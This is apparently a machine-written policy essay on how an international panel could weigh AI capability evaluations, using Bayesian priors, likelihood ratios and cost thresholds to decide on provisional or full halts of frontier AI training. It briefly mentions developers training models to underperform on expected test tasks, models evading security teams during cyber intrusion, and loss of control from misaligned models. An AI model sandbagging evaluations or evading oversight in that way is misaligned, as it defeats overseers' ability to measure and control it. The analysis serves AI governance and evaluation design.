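Suppose that before seeing any results, the panel thinks one in ten models of this kind can carry out the whole intrusion (a prior of 10 per cent). It then learns that one such model has passed a suite of component tasks that 90 per cent of capable models and 15 per cent of incapable models pass. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would be capable, and 90 of those would pass. Of the 900 incapable models, 135 would pass. Capable models would account for 90 of the 225 passes, so the probability that this model is capable is now 40 per cent.

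Forty per cent is above both thresholds, but a panel that called a halt after every such pass would be wrong six times out of ten. The formula still favours a halt because a miss does so much more harm than a false alarm. Governments might not accept that error rate, and after two or three needless halts they might ignore the next finding. The panel should count that loss of credibility as part of C.

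A suite also becomes less informative over time, as solutions leak and developers train their models on similar tasks. If 60 per cent of incapable models pass, they account for 540 of the 630 passes, so a model that passes has only a 14 per cent probability of being capable, which is above the 5 per cent bar but below the 25 per cent bar. AISI's hardest component tasks had this problem by May 2026. To prevent it, evaluators have to replace tasks regularly and keep measuring how often incapable models pass.

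The strength of the evidence is the pass rate of capable models divided by that of incapable ones, known as the likelihood ratio. It is 6 for the fresh suite and 1.5 for the worn one. Kaplow (2013), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, shows that various legal standards can take this form, with a court imposing a consequence when the evidence is strong enough. For the panel, the ratio has to exceed

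(C/L) × (1 − prior)/prior.

With a 10 per cent prior and L at 3 times C, the required ratio is 3, which a pass on the fresh suite meets but a pass on the worn suite does not. With L at 20 times C, the required ratio is 0.45. Because this is below 1, the panel should call a halt before seeing any test results, as its 10 per cent prior already exceeds the 5 per cent threshold. Only evidence that the model is incapable would then justify not halting. A failure on the fresh suite would be enough, since it lowers the probability to about 1 per cent. Anyone who accepts that prior and those costs has therefore put the burden of proof on the developer, perhaps without realising it.

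The pass rates are uncertain. Nobody can measure how often capable models pass until some models have the full capability. Evaluators can measure the rate for incapable models, but only imprecisely, because there are few frontier models to test. If 3 out of 20 incapable models passed, the observed rate would be 15 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 3 to 38 per cent. Depending on where the true rate fell in that range, the panel's figure of 40 per cent could become anything from 21 to 76 per cent, so it could be above or below the 25 per cent bar.

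The panel also has the thirty failed attempts at the whole intrusion. Suppose the suite's pass mark was eight tasks out of ten, so that the model passed and the probability that it is capable stood at 40 per cent. If "capable" means completing one run in ten, a capable model would fail thirty in a row about 4 per cent of the time, and the failures reduce the probability to under 3 per cent. If it means completing three runs in a hundred, a capable model would fail all thirty 40 per cent of the time, and the probability falls only to 21 per cent. The panel therefore cannot interpret the failed runs until the agreement specifies how often a model must succeed to count as capable.

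### Why honest panels can disagree

Panellists may agree on the test result and the pass rates and still reach different findings, because they started with different priors.

| Prior | Probability after a pass on the fresh suite | Probability after a pass on the worn suite |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 11% | 3% |
| 10% | 40% | 14% |
| 30% | 72% | 39% |

With a 25 per cent threshold, the two panellists both read the evidence correctly but still disagree about a halt. The one with the 2 per cent prior opposes it even after a pass on the fresh suite, and the one with the 30 per cent prior supports it even after a pass on the worn suite.

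More data would eventually make them agree, but data are scarce. Jackson and colleagues point out that flood forecasters can check their models against past floods, whereas the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened. Few experts know both the dangerous field and AI well enough to supply good estimates. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing several models built on different assumptions, since a conclusion that holds across all of them deserves more confidence.

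A panel can do something similar by publishing the priors above which its evidence would justify a halt. If a halt requires a probability of at least 25 per cent, a pass on the fresh suite justifies one for anyone whose prior was above about 5 per cent, and a pass on the worn suite does so for anyone whose prior was above about 18 per cent. Governments could then argue about the prior instead of the whole finding.

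Jackson and colleagues also suggest that enforcing a risk threshold may require conservative assumptions and upper-bound estimates. This is reasonable if the estimates are biased downwards, as they may be when evaluators have considered only some of the possible attacks. But the formula already accounts for the severity of a miss by lowering the probability required for a halt, so a panel that also raises its probability estimate for that reason counts the same concern twice.

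States may also put different values on C and L. The country with the most valuable AI industry has the most to lose from a halt, while one with poorly defended hospitals and power stations may gain the most from it. If two governments can each veto a finding, the higher bar applies, so a government with a bar of 5 per cent would have to wait until the probability reached the other's bar of 25 per cent.

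### Whether the parts give enough warning

Component results can serve as a warning only if they arrive before the full capability does. Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI describe three possible timings in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*:

- Evaluators detect the lesser abilities early enough for developers to put safety measures in place.
- The gap is shorter than expected, and the dangerous ability appears before the next scheduled evaluation.
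- The lesser and the dangerous abilities appear together, perhaps because one underlying improvement produces both, and there is no warning at all.

More frequent testing can solve the second problem. If the lead time is two months and evaluators test every six months, they have a one-in-three chance of testing within it. If the panel needs a month to reach a finding, evaluators would have to test every month to be sure of leaving enough time. In cyber, the lead time was about a year from the first expert-level component success, but only about two months from completing half an attack to completing a whole one, so a panel could have been in either of the first two situations depending on which result it was waiting for.

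More testing would not help in the third situation, because the same model would trigger both a rule based on component tasks and a rule based on full demonstrations. Only a limit that does not depend on test results, such as a cap on training compute, could take effect earlier. Nobody knows in advance which timing applies to a new capability, so a panel should not promise governments any particular amount of warning.

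### Arguments for acting on the parts

For some capabilities, a full demonstration would cause the harm the halt is meant to prevent. This is true of replication on the open internet but not of intrusion, which evaluators can test on a cyber range. Barnett and Thiergart add that training a powerful misaligned model, or using it inside the company, could lead to a loss of control. But that point also counts against relying on component results, since a model has to be trained before anyone can test it on component tasks. It better supports limits that apply before training, such as those in MIRI's own draft treaty.

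Governments also need time to check the finding, notify developers and make sure the computers have stopped. If the lead time is short, waiting for a full demonstration may use all of it. But a short lead time also limits what a government gains by acting on component results. If strong component results come two months before the first complete success, a halt based on them starts at most two months earlier. Running the complete test every month would recover about half of that time.

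A third argument is that failure on the complete task may be weak evidence of what the model can do. Barnett and Thiergart cite a benchmark of software flaws on which GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, at first exploited only 5 per cent of one type. With better supporting software, the same model exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. They also note that a model with some skill at several components might learn the missing ones from information it receives during the task. On this view, the panel's thirty failures might reflect a poor test setup.

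Someone could make this argument about any model that has failed any test, so it would justify a permanent halt. The panel can limit its use by deciding beforehand how much elicitation is enough. For example, it could accept a failure once a second team has tried independently and doubling the budget no longer improves the score.

### Arguments for waiting for the whole

Most component skills have harmless uses. Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, compare the parts of a dangerous capability to the skills of a thief who empties a vault. The thief needs to pick locks, which requires skill with tools and, in turn, good hand-eye coordination. But locksmiths also pick locks, and surgeons also need good coordination. Similarly, a model that finds software flaws is as useful to the people who fix them as to attackers, and a halt triggered by that skill alone would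 stop much ordinary progress in programming.

Evaluators could make false alarms rarer by requiring several skills at once, including some with few innocent uses, such as hiding from a company's security team. But the finding would then depend on evasion, which existing cyber ranges hardly test.

The losses from a worldwide halt are another reason to wait, but their size depends on what the halt covers and how long it lasts. Finke (2026) expects in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that people could probably go on using systems at least as powerful as today's under a limit on training. Such a halt would delay new benefits without removing existing ones. People would lose far less from three months of it than from three years, so these losses are a much stronger argument against an open-ended halt than against a brief one.

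Rival states may also distrust the tests. A government whose company is ahead may suspect that its competitors chose the tasks to stop that company. Finke expects organisations with money at stake to try to satisfy the wording of any condition for relaxing limits, whatever its purpose, and others to try to keep the limits in place even after AI development has become safe. The conditions for imposing a halt would create similar incentives. For example, a developer could train its model to do badly on the expected tasks, and a rival could lobby for tasks the model is known to pass.

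A complete run is harder to dispute than a partial demonstration, because observers from both countries can see whether the model took control of the network. A tester can still manipulate it by leaking a hint or leaving part of the network unsecured. Governments could reduce suspicion about both kinds of test by agreeing on tasks and pass marks before they know whose model will be tested, and by sending observers to each other's tests. However, exchanging observers would require each government to let foreign officials watch a test of its most sensitive technology.

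AI researchers disagree about rules of this kind. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including 11 current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviews covered red lines for systems that automate AI research, meaning limits that should trigger a major response from developers or governments. Participants disagreed about whether such limits were a good idea, and even supporters saw problems with them.

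One problem was that a more concrete red line may be less relevant to the danger. The panel faces the same choice between component scores, which are easy to check, and the full capability, which is closer to what people fear. Participants also doubted that anyone could verify compliance. One warned that a limit could be set too early and hold back beneficial work, or too late to be useful. Another described red lines as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", which helps explain why a government might still want one when it does not trust the other side's judgement.

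Almost all the participants favoured measures to increase transparency, and five clearly preferred these to fixed thresholds. Reporting requirements would give a panel the evidence it needs, though not a rule for when to call a halt. Half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected companies to use models that can do AI research only internally, so without a duty to report, the panel might never see the models that matter most. The study can't show how common these opinions are, because 157 of the 182 researchers invited did not take part, and the interviews took place before the incidents of 2026.

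### Four possible rules

An agreement could deal with partial evidence in at least four ways.

| Rule | What triggers the halt | Who bears the burden of proof | How the halt ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components alone | The model passes an agreed set of component tasks | The developer, once the model has passed | The developer shows that the model lacks the full capability or that safeguards are adequate |
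| Bottlenecks plus one complete run | The model passes every bottleneck component and completes one realistic end-to-end test | Whoever wants the halt | States agree that safeguards or defences are adequate |
| Provisional halt | Component results make the full capability plausible | Whoever wants the halt, with a low standard for starting it and a high one for extending it | It expires on a fixed date unless a confirming test succeeds |
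| Full demonstration only | The model succeeds repeatedly in realistic conditions, or in a real incident | Whoever wants the halt | States agree that safeguards or defences are adequate |

Under the first rule, the panel must document why the tasks together amount to the full capability, how often incapable models pass them, and when evaluators last measured that rate. It should also state its prior and how much harm it expects from a mistaken halt and from a miss, because these may affect the finding as much as the scores do. The developer can then try to show that the model fails the whole task despite strong elicitation, but proving an inability is so difficult that the halt might never end. This rule makes sense mainly when a miss would be disastrous and nobody can safely run a complete test.

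Proposals to use component results as warnings usually call for milder measures than a halt. Pistillo and Stix define components as skills without which the dangerous act is impossible, and arrange them in zones leading up to a red line. They want developers to report each component to an AI safety institute when they first detect it. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) recommends that standards bodies agree on a common list of components to serve as "penultimate redlines". *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) calls for more rigorous assurance once a model crosses an early-warning line, and *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends a significant buffer between the capabilities a project must report and those that would pause it. A treaty that required a halt based on component results alone would remove that buffer.

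The second rule asks for evidence about the parts even after a model has completed the whole task, because the test may have supplied one of them, as the misconfigured router on AISI's hardened range did. Separate tests can cover whatever the range left out. The panel would document the logs of the successful run, an independent check that nobody gave the model a hint, and the component scores for every step that the range supplied or simplified.

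Requiring a pass on every bottleneck could prevent a halt that is warranted. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all its finished runs on the hardened range but scored only about 52 per cent on Irregular's evasion tasks. If the agreement counted evasion as a bottleneck and set the pass mark at 60 per cent, there would be no halt, even if the model could easily take over networks. The rule should therefore accept success in a realistic complete run as proof of any component the run included, and require separate tests only for the rest.

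The fourth rule produces the fewest false alarms and the most misses. For the panel's intrusion, it would require repeated success against a network with a working security team, ideally confirmed by a second group of testers. The panel could also use a real incident if the logs showed that no human had helped. For replication and biological weapons, the rule would probably mean waiting for a disaster. Even so, it may be the only rule governments would accept. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that people may respond only to evidence of concrete harm, which is partly why they recommend incident reporting.

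### A provisional halt with a confirming test

The simple formula assumes that the panel must decide immediately, but it can often order another test first. Pauker and Kassirer extended their model to cover this situation. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes the result, in which a doctor does nothing below one probability of disease, starts treatment above a higher one, and investigates further between the two. According to *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, both thresholds depend on how accurate the extra test is.

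The same method works for a halt. Suppose a full halt would last two years, and a provisional halt would last three months and cause an eighth of the loss. Suppose also that the provisional halt prevents any harm while it lasts, and that evaluators use the time to run a confirming test, which detects 80 per cent of capable models and wrongly confirms 2 per cent of incapable ones. The option with the lowest expected loss then depends on the probability that the model is capable.

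| Loss avoided (L) | Continue training | Provisional halt and test | Full halt at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times C | Below 6% | 6% to 58% | Above 58% |
| 20 times C | Below 1% | 1% to 18% | Above 18% |

A pass on the fresh suite, which implied a probability of 40 per cent, now leads to a provisional halt if L is 3 times C. If L is 20 times C, the panel should go straight to a full halt, because a failed confirming test would lower the probability only to 12 per cent, still above the 5 per cent threshold, and so could not change the decision. A pass on the worn suite leads to a provisional halt in both cases, so two panels that disagree sevenfold about the ratio of L to C would take the same first step. This would help considerably in a negotiation between rivals.

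International trade law already allows provisional measures of this kind. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, a country can restrict an import before the science is settled. UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development, lists four requirements: the scientific evidence must be insufficient, and the country must base its measure on the relevant information available, seek the additional information it needs, and review the measure within a reasonable time.

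The panel could document a provisional halt under the same four headings: why the evidence falls short of a full finding, which component results make the capability plausible, which test will settle the matter, and what date the halt expires. A trade restriction affects one country's imports, but a halt would stop work everywhere, so "a reasonable time" would be too vague and the agreement should set the number of weeks.

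The confirming test also has to exist already. AISI's hardened range took five months to build, longer than the provisional halt in the example. Stelling and colleagues quote one company's promise to stop further development if its models exceed certain benchmark scores before its tests for dangerous capabilities are ready. A treaty could similarly let a provisional halt continue while a developer refuses access or has failed to supply a test it was obliged to prepare, so that the developer couldn't end the halt just by waiting for the deadline.

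Repeated provisional halts could add up to a permanent one. If a new model passed an outdated test suite every three months, and each pass triggered a three-month halt, training would never restart. The agreement would need to allow only one provisional halt per model unless new evidence emerged, and to withdraw a suite once too many models without the dangerous end-to-end capability passed it.

Of the four rules, this one suits cyber intrusion best, because evaluators can run a realistic confirming test within weeks. It suits biology less well. A trial large enough to detect a doubling of novices' success would need about 880 people, and recruiting them, giving them laboratory time and analysing the results would probably take far longer than three months. For replication, the best available confirming test would run on a large simulated internet that omits some of the real obstacles. In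 biology and replication, the panel may therefore know little more at the end of a provisional halt than it did at the start, and it would then have to choose between the first rule and the fourth.

### Ending a full halt

A provisional halt can end when the model fails a test, but a full halt needs a different condition for ending. Once a panel has established that a model can take over a defended network, retesting the model will not change that finding. According to the formula, when p is close to 1, the halt remains worthwhile as long as L is positive, and L shrinks as defenders repair their systems and developers improve their safeguards. The halt should end when the losses from another six months of it would exceed the harm those months would prevent.

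Treaties offer little guidance on how to recognise that point. Finke examined agreements on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found none that specified the conditions under which it would end because it had achieved its purpose. Most of their provisions deal with states that want to leave early. Scher and colleagues intend their draft to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, but that aim doesn't include a test for whether states have reached it.

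Finke compares several conditions for relaxing a cap on training compute. A fixed time limit is easy to verify and has many precedents, but the danger may remain when it expires, and developers who expect the cap to lapse can prepare to expand as soon as it does. An absence of AI-related incidents is also fairly easy to check, but anyone who wanted the cap to continue could cause an incident, and a quiet period under restrictions doesn't show that training without them would be safe. Progress in safety research and in society's defences would track the danger most accurately, but experts have not agreed on how much progress is enough.

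Finke's solution is a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Five years is much too long for a halt triggered by one intrusion finding, since both C and L could change completely in that time. The procedure would still work with shorter periods, such as a six-month halt that expires unless both governments renew it. A standing body of experts would advise them on defences.

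Finke suggests that restrictions based directly on capabilities might not need conditions for relaxing them, because they would track the danger without a proxy. That could be true of a ban on one dangerous system. A general halt also stops the training of untested models that might be harmless, so it still needs a way to end.

A state that disagrees with the panel may also leave. Finke would allow withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, a period based on the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. His main concern is a country outside the agreement that begins to catch up, but a signatory could use the same clause to escape an unwelcome finding. The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and North Korea used one in 2003 to announce its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a withdrawal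 that many other parties still do not recognise. A government that gave notice after a halt began would remain bound throughout a three-month provisional halt, but it could escape most of a two-year one.
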